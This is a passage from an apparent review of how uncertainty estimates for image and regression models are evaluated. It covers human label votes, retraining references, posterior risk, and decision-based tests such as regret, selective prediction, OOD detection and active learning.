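A vote of 49 to 1 has an entropy of 0.14 bits, and a unanimous vote has an entropy of zero. An evaluator can check whether u(x) ranks the images in the same order as the vote entropy, as Kirchhof and colleagues did when they compared R-AUROC with human uncertainty. Vote entropy measures only aleatoric uncertainty, because the votes don't depend on the model. For epistemic uncertainty, Paplhám and colleagues use the vote shares to compute each model's regret.

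Some evidence suggests that the votes contain information about the images and not just careless clicks. Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of network on the vote shares instead of single labels. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less typical examples of the same classes, such as zebras counted as horses. Other ways of softening the labels didn't match human uncertainty as well.

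*Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022) combines ten datasets with several labels per image, including CIFAR-10H, into a benchmark called DCIC. They built it to test methods that correct faulty labels, but it also serves as reference data for uncertainty. The table shows six of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Images | Average labels per image | Labels that agree with the majority |
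|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 | 51 | 95% |
| Plankton | 12,280 | 24 | 93% |
| Turkey | 8,040 | 15 | 92% |
| Benthic (seafloor life) | 4,867 | 4.5 | 83% |
| Quality MRI | 310 | 100 | 72% |
| Pig | 10,237 | 7 | 65% |

None of the six datasets combines many images, many labels and much disagreement. In CIFAR-10H, people mostly agree on how to label most images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) computes a label uncertainty score from the votes, which is below 0.1 for more than 80% of the images. The order of those images by vote entropy must depend largely on a few stray clicks. The remaining images are probably more useful for testing, since the same paper finds that classifiers tend to make their mistakes on images with higher label uncertainty.

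### Objections to votes as the truth

People also click the wrong label for reasons unrelated to the image. Schmarje and colleagues distinguish mistakes, which could be corrected, from real ambiguity, which can come from poor image quality or an unclear task. But they use "noisy" and "ambiguous" as synonyms because they often can't tell the causes apart. One CIFAR-10 image has the official label "cat", but only 4% of participants chose it. The checks in CIFAR-10H were fairly lenient, since someone who failed two of about ten obvious images stayed in the data. Most of the ranking would stay the same if everyone made mistakes equally often on every image, but each image has a different set of voters, and some are more careless than others.

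Even with perfectly careful voters, 50 votes are a small sample. If 60% of all people would say "cat", the share of "cat" votes among 50 voters has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 50}$, or about 0.07. "Dog" would get more votes than "cat" in about 6% of such samples. With five votes, roughly the average in Benthic, "dog" would get more votes in 32% of samples.

Small samples also make images look clearer than they are. For the same 60–40 image, the true entropy is 0.97 bits, but the entropy of five votes averages only 0.80, because five people often agree by chance. This would matter less if every image had the same number of votes. In the plankton data, images have an average of 24 votes with a standard deviation of 44, so some will have a lower entropy simply because fewer people looked at them. Over thousands of images, random errors in the votes average out and mostly weaken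 the measured correlations, but an error that depends on the number of votes may not average out.

A more basic objection is that votes measure what people can distinguish, and a model may distinguish more or less. Most people can't tell two similar species of gull apart and would split their votes, but an ornithologist could, and so might a model trained on expert labels. The high entropy of the votes would then reflect the choice of voters. Peterson and colleagues accept humans as the standard because nobody can sample from the true distribution of labels for natural images.

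Votes can misrepresent people's uncertainty about unseen classes when the list of labels omits the correct one. If participants see a sharp photograph of a fox and can choose only "cat" or "dog", they may well split evenly, although none of them doubts that it is a fox. To use votes for foxes, the evaluator has to add "fox" to the list. This is possible because the list doesn't have to match the model's training classes, but every new dataset needs new votes. The wages for CIFAR-10H came to about $3,900, which is affordable once but not for every dataset that someone might want to test.

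### Retraining on fresh data

The other approach is to generate the data. Researchers who choose the process that produces the labels, as Pignet and colleagues did with their two clouds of points, know $p(y \mid x)$ exactly, so they can check estimates of aleatoric uncertainty against it. To check estimates of epistemic uncertainty, they also need a standard for how unsure a model should be after training on limited data.

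Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose to get this standard by retraining:

1. Draw a new training set of size N from the known process.
2. Train the same kind of model on it and record its prediction for x.
3. Repeat many times and look at how the predictions are distributed.

The reference distribution is the distribution of predictions a model would make if trained on different datasets. If the predicted probability of "cat" ranges from 0.4 to 0.9 depending on the training data, a model trained on one of those datasets should give a high uncertainty estimate for its prediction. If the probabilities all lie between 0.68 and 0.72, the estimate should be low.

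In their experiment, each input was a single number x, and the label was 1 with probability $0.5 + 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$. The researchers retrained a small network 100 times and compared the spread of its predictions with the Beta distributions from evidential networks. The two differed substantially at every training set size (100, 500 and 1,000 examples), especially for x outside the range of the training data.

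Some evidential methods compute the loss from the average probability. Beta(7, 3) and Beta(70, 30) have the same average, so they give the same loss, and repeated training runs on the same data produced distributions of very different widths. Other methods average the loss over every probability in the distribution. Any spread then increases the loss, so the best distribution has no width, however little data there is. In practice, researchers add a penalty for distributions that are too narrow, so the width depends on the penalty strength they choose. Jürgens and colleagues prove only that the learned distribution must differ from the reference distribution for some penalty strength and some input, but in their experiments none of the six strengths they tried came close to the reference.

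They don't regard their reference as the truth about epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the network, the loss and the training algorithm. They also point out that OOD detection needs only a ranking, which may be why evidential methods do well there. A method can fail to match the reference widths and still rank the inputs usefully.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, extend the idea by varying the random seed as well as the data. They drew 20 datasets and trained 10 networks on each, which separates the variation due to the seed from the variation due to the data. Suppose two networks trained on dataset A predict 4 and 6 for some input, and two trained on dataset B predict 9 and 11. Within each dataset the variance is 1. The averages for the two datasets, 5 and 10, have a variance of 6.25, so the total is 7.25. An ordinary ensemble trains all its members on the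 same data, so an ensemble trained on A would give a variance of 1 and leave out the 6.25 that comes from the choice of dataset.

In their experiments, a ten-member ensemble had a smaller spread than the reference distribution, and every other method they tested also fell short. Even ensembles whose members were each trained on a resampled version of the data underestimated the total, though one might expect resampling to capture the missing part.

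Spread also misses errors that all the networks share. Jiménez and colleagues tested an ensemble on a curve that oscillates quickly on the left, where the data have almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where they have a lot. On the left, the networks hadn't yet learned the true curve but agreed with each other, so the epistemic estimate was low. The ensemble counted their persistent errors as noise in the data, which made the aleatoric estimate high where the true value was close to zero. The researchers recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for shared errors separately on held-out data.

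### Averaging over every plausible truth

Wizgall and colleagues object that retraining describes datasets a model might have received, not the one it did. Suppose most random samples of animal photographs include some taken at night, but ours has none. Networks trained on the other samples may make similar predictions for night photographs. The reference distribution would then be narrow for those photographs, even though our network should be uncertain about them.

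They also object to using regret. A model with no data in some region may match the truth there by luck, so its regret is zero, but it had no way of knowing that it was right. Their alternative is to ask how well the model's prediction would do on average across all the functions that could have produced its training data. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible function before any data arrive, and condition it on the training set $\mathcal{S}$ to get a posterior. The *posterior risk* of a prediction $\hat a(x)$ is

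$$R_{\mathcal S}(\hat a; x) = \mathbb{E}_{F \mid \mathcal S}\,\mathbb{E}_{Y \mid x, F}\big[\ell(\hat a(x), Y)\big],$$

where the outer average is over the plausible functions F and the inner one over the noise in the outcome Y. For squared error it splits into three parts:

$$R_{\mathcal S}(\hat a; x) = \underbrace{\sigma^2_\varepsilon(x)}_{\text{Bayes error}} + \underbrace{\sigma_f^2(x)}_{\text{spread of plausible functions}} + \underbrace{(\hat a(x) - m(x))^2}_{\text{deployment gap}}.$$

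Here $\sigma^2_\varepsilon(x)$ is the variance of the noise, and $m(x)$ and $\sigma_f^2(x)$ are the mean and variance of the plausible functions' values at $x$. The first part is aleatoric and the other two are epistemic.

Suppose a model predicts the strength of concrete from its recipe. For one unusual recipe, two functions that fit the training data equally well give strengths of 10 and 14. The noise variance is 4, and the model predicts 15.

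| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes error | Noise variance | 4 |
| Spread of plausible functions | Variance of 10 and 14 | 4 |
| Deployment gap | $(15 - 12)^2$ | 9 |
| Posterior risk | Sum | 17 |

The regret is 25 if the true strength is 10 and 1 if it is 14, so the epistemic uncertainty is the average of the two, 13. An ensemble whose members all predict 15 would give an estimate of zero. Regret relates to posterior risk much as a single right-or-wrong label relates to the probability of an error, since each includes chance variation that an estimate could not predict.

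### Seventeen methods on constructed tasks

The calculation requires the prior, which nobody knows for real data. Wizgall and colleagues therefore took 13 real tables of data, on subjects such as concrete, diamonds and white wine, and replaced only the column to be predicted. They generated the new values by drawing a function from a prior they chose, applying it to the inputs and adding noise. They then conditioned the same prior on the training set, so the posterior was correct by construction. To check the computation, they measured how often the true function lay within the posterior's 90% interval, and it did so about 90% of the time.

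They used three priors: Gaussian processes, which are distributions over curves; sums of 200 decision trees, which produce step functions; and small neural networks. They combined these with four noise patterns and two kinds of training set, one spread evenly over the inputs and one that left out the fifth of the data farthest from the centre. With 13 tables, this made 312 tasks, and they repeated each one with ten random seeds.

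Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between a method's estimates and the true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Two methods did best on both types: VLGP, a Gaussian process model that uses a second process for the noise, and SNGP-Het, a neural network with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer. An evidential network and a version of *DEUP* did worst on epistemic uncertainty.

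*DEUP* did poorly here, although loss prediction was among the best methods on R-AUROC. The results don't necessarily conflict, because estimates of total risk do well on R-AUROC, while this benchmark scores only the epistemic part. The data are also very different, with a table of concrete recipes in one case and photographs of birds in the other. But the contrast suggests that a high R-AUROC doesn't imply good estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

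Every method's epistemic estimates followed the spread of plausible functions more closely than they followed the spread and the deployment gap together. So the estimates responded to a lack of data but tended to miss the model's own errors, as Jiménez and colleagues had found with ensembles. The estimates agreed only weakly with regret. This must be partly because regret depends on chance, which would limit how well even a perfect estimate could agree with it.

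In the benchmark's tasks, the true noise and the true spread of plausible functions were also correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.42, partly because noisy data make it harder to determine the function. This casts doubt on the common practice of concluding that a method has failed to separate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty if its two estimates are highly correlated. Ensembles had a correlation of 0.36 between their estimates, slightly below the true value. One evidential method based on decision trees had a correlation of 1.00, because it calculates its epistemic estimate by dividing the aleatoric one by another output, and this division barely changed the ranking.

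Knowing the true values also let the researchers test a possible cause of bad estimates. A network may map unfamiliar inputs to the same embeddings as familiar ones, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, where dogs and cats overlapped. Spectral normalisation helps to preserve distances between inputs by limiting how much each layer can stretch them. It raised the correlation with the true values by about 0.1 for the four methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from the features of a single network. Strong weight decay, another way of restraining a network, raised it by at most about half as much. Spectral normalisation did not improve ensembles' estimates, probably because these come from disagreement between networks rather than from distances.

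### Red wine and white wine

If the values are known, one can also test a proxy directly. Wizgall and colleagues checked whether the models trained on white wine had higher epistemic uncertainty on red wine, which was described by the same eleven chemical measurements. They then used Kendall's W to compare the ranking of methods on this OOD test with the ranking from their benchmark. For two rankings, W is 1 if they are identical and 0.5 if they are unrelated.

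Red wines differ so much from white ones that the Mahalanobis distance to the training data separates them almost perfectly. With this difference present, OOD detection looked like an excellent proxy, with a W of 0.89. When red and white wines were selected at matching distances, which left 134 of each on average, W fell to between 0.49 and 0.64, depending on the definition of epistemic uncertainty. The table shows the AUROC values for telling red from white.

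| Score | All wines | Matched distances |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| VLGP | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Ensemble | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| True spread of plausible functions (Gaussian process tasks only) | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Classifier trained to tell red from white | 1.00 | 0.95 |

On the matched wines, even the true spread reaches only 0.64, while a classifier trained to identify red wines reaches 0.95. Red wines can still be identified from their measurements, but most of what distinguishes them has little to do with how uncertain a prediction should be. A method that scored close to 0.95 here would therefore detect red wines very well but estimate epistemic uncertainty poorly.

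The ensemble came closest to the true difference in spread between red and white wines. The true spread was 1.36 times as high on the matched red wines as on the white ones, and the ensemble's estimate was 1.49 times as high. VLGP's estimate hardly changed, and SNGP-Het's fell slightly. But once the researchers controlled for distance, VLGP's estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the true spread, against 0.37 for the ensemble. VLGP was much better at ranking wines by uncertainty, but its estimates did not reflect the higher uncertainty of red wines as a group. In URL, too, the methods that ranked new images best were often not the best at distinguishing new images from old ones.

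The test covers one pair of datasets, and the researchers say it illustrates the point but does not establish it. The W of 0.64 for posterior risk corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.28, so a weak association may remain.

### A known truth for embeddings

The reference distributions so far are for predictions, but the uncertainty estimates that people apply to new classes often belong to embeddings. In *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023) define a correct distribution for embeddings too. They assume that a hidden vector generates each image. A blurred photograph, or a flat view of a solid object, could have come from many hidden vectors, so the correct answer is a distribution over them. They prove that MCInfoNCE, which represents each image as a distribution in the embedding space, recovers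 this correct distribution, including its width, up to a rotation of the space. The rotation is harmless because it changes neither the widths nor the distances between embeddings.

The proof needs no class labels, so it would apply to photographs of foxes as well as dogs if they came from the assumed process. Real photographs may not follow that process, and real networks have limited data. Although MCInfoNCE ranked first on URL, it was only a little better than guessing. Some of this shortfall may come from R-AUROC, which also counts epistemic errors that MCInfoNCE doesn't try to predict. Still, a guarantee on constructed data clearly can't replace a test on real images.

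### From constructed tasks to foxes

Wizgall and colleagues' results depend on the three priors they chose. Tree-based methods ranked about four places higher when the true function came from the tree prior. The overall order was fairly stable across the priors, with a W of 0.81, and the best and worst methods stayed the same. But the neural network prior uses only small networks, which may produce smoother functions than large ones would. The methods ranked similarly under all three definitions (posterior risk, the spread of plausible functions and regret), with a W of 0.93.

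The experiments also cover only regression, where the model predicts a number. Red wines and the inputs left out of training are new to the model, but it could still predict the correct number for each, whereas a dog-and-cat classifier has no correct label for a fox. The formulas for posterior risk extend to classification, but the researchers leave classification experiments for future work.

Unseen classes would be difficult even then. To compute the posterior risk for a photograph of a fox, the evaluator needs a prior that includes foxes and must condition it on training data that contain only dogs and cats. Those data hold almost no information about how likely an orange animal with pointed ears is to belong to a third class, especially if somebody removed the foxes on purpose. The "true" uncertainty about foxes would therefore come mostly from the evaluator's prior assumptions.

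## The view that uncertainty can only be judged for a stated decision

Some researchers judge an uncertainty estimate by how it will be used, rather than against one true uncertainty. A user might leave uncertain photographs unclassified, send them to an expert, or pay somebody to label them. An estimate that works for one of these uses may fail at another, so these researchers think a test means little unless the evaluator states the use.

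### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, imagine somebody who has to act without knowing some fact $z$, such as the number of deer in a photograph. A model supplies probabilities $p$ for $z$, and a loss $\ell(a,z)$ gives the cost of action $a$ for each possible value. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss, and that lowest expected loss is the uncertainty:

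$$h[p] = \min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\,[\ell(a,z)].$$

$h$ is the variance when the action is to name a number and the loss is the squared error, and the entropy when the action is to state probabilities and the loss is the log loss. Variance and entropy can rank the same photographs in opposite orders.

| The model's beliefs about the number of deer | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10, equally likely | 25 | 1 bit |
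| 4, 5, 6 or 7, equally likely | 1.25 | 2 bits |

Two valid measures of uncertainty can rank the two photographs differently. Someone estimating the size of a herd, for whom large mistakes matter most, should be more uncertain about the first photograph, while someone graded by log loss on the exact count should be more uncertain about the second.

This definition uses only the model's own beliefs, so a confidently mistaken model has a low $h$. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore insist on also testing against outside data, and warn that this data may be flawed too. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) calls their work the closest to its own and describes it as treating uncertainty, external evaluation and the spread of the data as separate objects.

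They also argue that epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data could reduce, has no fixed value until somebody specifies which data will be collected next. More photographs of dogs and cats would do little to reduce a classifier's uncertainty about foxes, while photographs of foxes might remove most of it.

### One ensemble, several uncertainties

Hofman and colleagues apply the same idea to ensembles. Suppose two networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 on one image, and 0.6 and 0.3 on another. The usual disagreement formula, which corresponds to log loss, gives 0.09 bits for the first image and 0.07 for the second. Under 0/1 loss, epistemic uncertainty is the expected gain in accuracy from learning which network is right. Both networks predict "cat" on the first image, so the gain is zero. On the second, the average probability of "cat" is 0.45, so the ensemble predicts "dog".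 Switching to "cat" would gain 0.2 if the first network is right, and there is nothing to gain if the second is right. The expected gain is therefore 0.1, which makes the second image the more uncertain one under 0/1 loss, the reverse of the order under log loss.

The researchers point out that the best order in selective prediction follows the risk, which depends on the evaluator's loss. A user graded on 0/1 loss should therefore not rank inputs by entropy. In OOD detection, the log-loss measure did best. For an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against CIFAR-100, it had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.852 for the Brier measure and 0.762 for the 0/1 measure. In active learning, where a model chooses which inputs people should label next, the 0/1 measure did best among the epistemic measures. The gap between the log and Brier measures is small, but all three came from the same ensemble,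 so differences between networks can't explain the results.

### Four tasks and their ideal scores

Paplhám and colleagues ask which score would be perfect for each task that researchers use to test epistemic uncertainty.

| Task | What the user does with a high-scoring input | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|
| Selective prediction | Declines it, to avoid errors | Risk |
| Regret task | Declines it, to avoid errors that a better model would not make | Regret |
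| OOD detection | Flags it as foreign | Density ratio |
| Active learning | Asks for its label | Expected error reduction |

The regret task comes from *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplhám, 2025), whose model declines an input when its expected regret exceeds a fixed cost. Suppose a declined photograph goes to an expert who answers as well as anybody could. If people split evenly between "cat" and "dog", the expert will also be wrong half the time, so paying for a second opinion gains nothing. The expected gain from asking the expert equals the regret. To score an uncertainty estimate, the evaluator draws a risk-coverage curve with the average regret in place of the error rate. Paplhám and colleagues rescale the area under this curve so that the ideal ordering of inputs scores 0 and a random one scores 1.

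They also built a curve-fitting problem in which they could calculate every ideal score. The true curve oscillates quickly on the left, the training data have a gap near the middle, and the noise is large on the right. For each score, they selected the fifth of the inputs that ranked highest. The inputs with the highest risk were in the noisy region, those with the highest regret were where the fitted curve was wrong, and those ranked highest by the density ratio were where there was little training data. Only 26% of the inputs selected by risk or regret were selected by both. The inputs selected by risk had almost no overlap with those selected by the remaining scores.

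### Every trade-off between risk and regret

A user may care about both risk and regret, for example by wanting to answer as many inputs as possible while keeping the average of each below a limit. Write $A(x)$ for the Bayes risk at $x$, which is the aleatoric part, and $E(x)$ for the regret, which is the epistemic part. Paplhám and colleagues prove that for any pair of limits that can be met, the best rule accepts $x$ when

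$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,E(x) \le \tau,$$

for some threshold $\tau$ and some weight $\lambda$ between 1/2 and 1.

One can think of the limits as two budgets. Accepting an input adds $A(x) + E(x)$ to the total risk and $E(x)$ to the total regret. If a unit of risk has the price $a$ and a unit of regret the price $b$, accepting the input costs

$$a\,(A + E) + b\,E = a\,A + (a+b)\,E.$$

The best rule accepts the inputs whose weighted sum is below some threshold. Dividing the sum by $2a+b$ makes the two weights add up to 1, which gives the formula above. The epistemic part's weight is always at least as large as the other weight, because the epistemic part counts towards both limits. Only the limit on risk matters when $\lambda = 1/2$, which is selective prediction, and only the limit on regret matters when $\lambda = 1$.

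Paplhám and colleagues illustrate the difference with two images, scored by log loss.

| Image | $A$ | $E$ | Score at $\lambda = 1/2$ | Score at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People split evenly, and the model gives "cat" 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Everybody says "cat", and the model gives it 0.55 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Selective prediction declines the first image before the second, and the regret task does the opposite. The order changes at a $\lambda$ of about 0.54, so a little extra weight on avoidable errors is enough to reverse it.

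The theorem assumes that ties between inputs are negligible. This assumption fails under 0/1 loss, where regret is zero whenever the model picks the most likely class. The best rule may then have to accept a random share of the tied inputs. The theorem also doesn't cover OOD detection or active learning, whose ideal scores aren't combinations of $A(x)$ and $E(x)$.

### Active learning as a test

In active learning, a model starts with a few labelled inputs, picks more from an unlabelled pool, and trains again once people have labelled them. Researchers use this to test epistemic uncertainty because more data should reduce it. For a single label, the ideal score of an input $x$ is

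$$s(x) = R(\mathcal{D}) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[R(\mathcal{D} \cup \{(x,y)\})\big],$$

where $R(\mathcal{D})$ is the average risk, over all inputs, of a model trained on the data $\mathcal{D}$. This is the expected error reduction. Calculating it exactly would mean retraining the network for every candidate and every possible label, so in practice people use approximations.

Regret is measured on one input, while expected error reduction takes all inputs into account. Suppose a strange photograph has a regret of 0.6, but photographs like it make up one in 10,000 inputs. Even if labeling it removed the regret on all of them, the average risk would fall by 0.00006. A common kind of photograph might have a regret of 0.1 but make up a tenth of the inputs. If one label halved that regret, the average risk would fall by 0.005.

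Paplhám and colleagues tested this directly, using the several human labels that DCIC has for every image in the pool. They selected images by the model's true regret, which a perfect estimate would match. On seven DCIC datasets, this was at best slightly better than choosing at random when they trained on the full distribution of human labels. When they trained on one label per image, it was worse than random on six of the seven. Ordinary scores such as entropy, computed from the same network, did better than the true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. A perfect estimate of regret could therefore fail this test.

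The result was different on APPA-REAL, a set of face photographs for which several people guessed each person's age. There, choosing by true regret beat random choice for all fourteen methods, but choosing by the method's own uncertainty estimate did even better for ten of them.

Good networks also tend to score well in active learning, whatever the quality of their uncertainty estimates. Paplhám and colleagues compared 31 ways of choosing images for the same type of network on CIFAR-10. Under Brier loss, the active learning score had a rank correlation of 0.98 with how low the retrained networks' average regret was, but only 0.47 with how well an uncertainty estimate ordered that regret. Under log loss, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.17.

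Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) report similar problems in their paper on *probly*, a software library for building and testing uncertainty estimates. On two datasets of tabular data, most methods did not beat an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen examples. None beat the same network with margin sampling, which picks the inputs whose two most likely classes have the closest probabilities. Estimates of total uncertainty consistently did better than estimates of epistemic uncertainty. The researchers suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundary between classes, where labels are useful. On CIFAR-10, ensembles did best, but mostly because they were better classifiers. Even when trained on randomly chosen images, they matched a single network that used margin sampling.

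The ideal score does match regret in one version of active learning, where the goal is to learn as much as possible about the model's parameters from a single label. For an exact Bayesian model, that score is the model's disagreement, which equals its expected regret under log loss. Benchmarks usually measure the accuracy of the retrained model instead. Bickford Smith and colleagues add that, with little data, disagreement can be a poor estimate of how much a model's predictions will change in the long run.

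### How differently the tests rank methods

Different ideal scores may not matter in practice if the same methods do well on every test. To check whether they do, Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods, including ensembles, dropout and evidential networks, on CIFAR-10H and APPA-REAL. They added a fifteenth method for the eight real datasets in DCIC. Each method used the same networks for every test except active learning, which required retraining.

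The table shows how closely the ranking of methods on the regret task matched their ranking on the other tests. Where there are two values, the first is for near-OOD test sets and the second is for far-OOD test sets. The DCIC medians leave out three datasets on which the regret ranking changed too much between training runs.

| Rank correlation with the regret task | CIFAR-10H | DCIC, median | APPA-REAL |
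|---|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret task, another training run | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

Chance differences between training runs can't explain the low values on CIFAR-10H, because a second run gave almost the same regret ranking. OOD detection results were also consistent, with a correlation of 0.92 between the near and far test sets. But with only fourteen methods, any correlation below 0.53 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a moderate link remains possible.

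Some methods ranked very differently on OOD detection and the regret task. DDU, which measures how densely the training embeddings lie around an input, was the best OOD detector on DCIC, with an average AUROC of 0.92, but came fourteenth out of fifteen on regret. A Bayesian network that learns a distribution for each of its weights came second on regret, although its OOD detection was no better than guessing.

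The two tests use different images, however. The regret task ranks known images against one another, while OOD detection compares known images with foreign ones. A low correlation means success at one doesn't predict success at the other, but it doesn't show whether a good detector would order the foreign images well.

The ranking of methods on the regret task also depends on the choice of loss. On CIFAR-10H, the rankings under log, Brier and 0/1 loss had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44 with one another. The evidential network came first under log loss, second under 0/1 loss and thirteenth under Brier loss. Its first place depended partly on the rescaling, which removes the overall size of a model's regret. Without rescaling, it had the worst area of all fourteen methods under log loss. The rescaled score rewarded it because its regret, though large, was easy to locate. R-AUROC has the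 same problem with models that make many predictable mistakes. The disagreement with OOD detection doesn't depend on the rescaling, since the correlations without it were 0.14 and 0.10.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) had already compared nineteen methods on thirteen tasks, though not on regret. They found that no single method was best at everything and concluded, "There is no general uncertainty". The rankings also varied between datasets. For nine of the thirteen tasks, the rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less.

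### Why selective prediction agrees with regret

The correlation of 0.96 between selective prediction and the regret task depends on the data and on how the researchers trained the networks. Where the two agree, selective prediction is a convenient replacement because it needs only one label per image. Selective prediction orders images by $A(x) + E(x)$ and the regret task orders them by $E(x)$, so they can disagree only when the aleatoric part, $A(x)$, changes the order. It rarely does on CIFAR-10H, where people agree about most of the photographs and regret makes up 69% of the risk. The rank correlation between risk and regret across those images is 0.99.

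In Treeversity#6, a DCIC dataset of tree photographs, the agreement depended on the training labels.

| Training labels for Treeversity#6 | Share of risk that is regret | Correlation of risk and regret across images | Correlation of the two method rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per image | 59% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| All the human labels | 23% | 0.52 | 0.25 |

In the second case, the regret ranking was still fairly stable between training runs (correlation 0.82), so noise is unlikely to explain the 0.25.

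An example suggests why the labels matter. Suppose people labelling a photograph split 60 to 40 between two species. A network trained only on single labels may give the first species a probability of 0.99. Its regret under log loss is then 1.18, compared with 0.01 if it gave 0.99 to a species everyone agreed on. The ambiguous photograph has both higher aleatoric uncertainty and higher regret, so the two tests agree. A network that has learned the 60–40 split has no regret on that photograph, but its risk is still 0.67. Better training can therefore make selective prediction a worse substitute for the regret task.

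### Whether correlated estimates have failed

This also matters when testing whether a method has separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues applied a standard formula that splits a model's total uncertainty into these two parts. The two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 on ImageNet for all twelve methods the formula applied to, and at least 0.93 on CIFAR-10 for eleven of the twelve. The researchers concluded that the two estimates measured much the same thing.

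Like Wizgall and colleagues, Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities can also be correlated. Across CIFAR-10H images, the correlation between the Bayes risk and the regret was 0.87, about twice the value in the constructed tasks.

Mucsányi and colleagues had partly anticipated this. ImageNet has fewer ambiguous photographs than clear ones, so a model also has less experience with the ambiguous ones. They compared human disagreement with the models' epistemic estimates and put the unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45, well below 0.78. But errors in those epistemic estimates could have lowered the figure, and Paplhám and colleagues didn't measure regret on ImageNet, so the reply is more convincing for CIFAR-10.

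As further evidence, Mucsányi and colleagues paired an ordinary classifier's uncertainty with the Mahalanobis distance, and the two had a correlation of only 0.15. This low correlation shows that the estimates can differ, but not that either is accurate. The Mahalanobis detector was tuned on the same corruptions it was tested on, and it was poor at finding errors among ordinary images. If the true quantities have a correlation of 0.87, at least one estimate in a pair with a correlation of 0.15 must be inaccurate.

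A better test is whether two estimates help with decisions. Paplhám and colleagues measured each method's shortfall from the ideal rule across all trade-offs between risk and regret, where 0 is ideal and 1 is random. They compared the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates with its best single estimate. On Pig and Treeversity#6, where risk and regret clearly differ, the weighted sum reduced the typical method's shortfall by only 4% and 9%, leaving 0.40 and 0.28. So Mucsányi and colleagues seem to have been right that current methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty badly, even though a high correlation is weak evidence for this.

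### Regret on unseen classes

All of these regret measurements used test images from the same source as the training data. For foxes, the regret task has the same problem as AUROC for errors. Under 0/1 loss, a dog-and-cat classifier has a risk of 1 on every fox. If the best possible predictor can also answer only "dog" or "cat", its risk is 1 too, and the regret is zero for every fox. If the best predictor can answer "fox", the regret is 1 for any recognisable fox. Either way, a sharp image of a fox and a slightly blurry one get the same regret.

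For nearest-neighbour retrieval, regret could be defined as the extra chance of a wrong neighbour compared with the best possible embedding, but nobody has measured this. R-AUROC, which covers total risk, would probably give similar results to a test based on regret if most errors on the new images came from the model's lack of knowledge. That seems plausible for sharp photographs of gulls that a network never learned to tell apart, but less so for wildlife photographs too dark for anybody to identify.

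On familiar data, tests based on errors often agree with the regret task, while OOD detection usually doesn't. Nobody has shown that this pattern holds on unseen classes, so it isn't enough reason to prefer R-AUROC to OOD detection there.

### Models released before anybody knows their uses

Naming the decision first is difficult for the developer of a pretrained model. Thousands of people may download an image network to search photographs, sort plankton or read scans, and the developer can't ask each of them for a loss function. Bickford Smith and colleagues admit that the right loss can be hard to know. One option they mention is to treat the loss as random, which would mean averaging over the losses users might have. Park and colleagues did something similar when they averaged an embedding's performance over many classification tasks.

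Kirchhof and colleagues designed URL for such models, and the three researchers who wrote *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* had all worked on URL a year earlier. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. R-AUROC tests a particular decision, whether to trust the nearest neighbour. It is a general test only if estimates that do well on that decision also do well on others.

There is some evidence for this on known classes. Mucsányi and colleagues found that scores on most tasks were moderately correlated across the methods they tested on ImageNet, except for OOD detection. A developer could therefore use one test for finding errors and another for detecting OOD inputs, without anticipating every use. *probly* has a similar aim. Its developers want a shared standard for evaluation, but they report each task separately and do not treat the quality of uncertainty as "a single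 abstract property".

The theorem about risk and regret suggests that a developer could instead publish separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for each input and let users choose how to weight them. If both estimates were accurate, they would be enough for every trade-off between risk and regret under a given loss, but the epistemic estimate would add little with current methods.

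## Does uncertainty learned on some images carry over to others?

Developers can release a pretrained image network with an uncertainty estimate that users can apply to their own photographs without further training. Kirchhof and colleagues built such an estimate in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, starting from loss prediction, one of the best-performing methods on URL.

### Predicting the loss

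Loss prediction adds a small network, called a head, on top of an image classifier. The head takes an embedding and outputs one number, u(x). The training images have labels, so the classifier has a loss on each of them, and the head learns to predict that loss. In URL, the classifier and the head trained together by minimising

$$\ell(x) + \big(u(x) - \ell(x)\big)^2,$$

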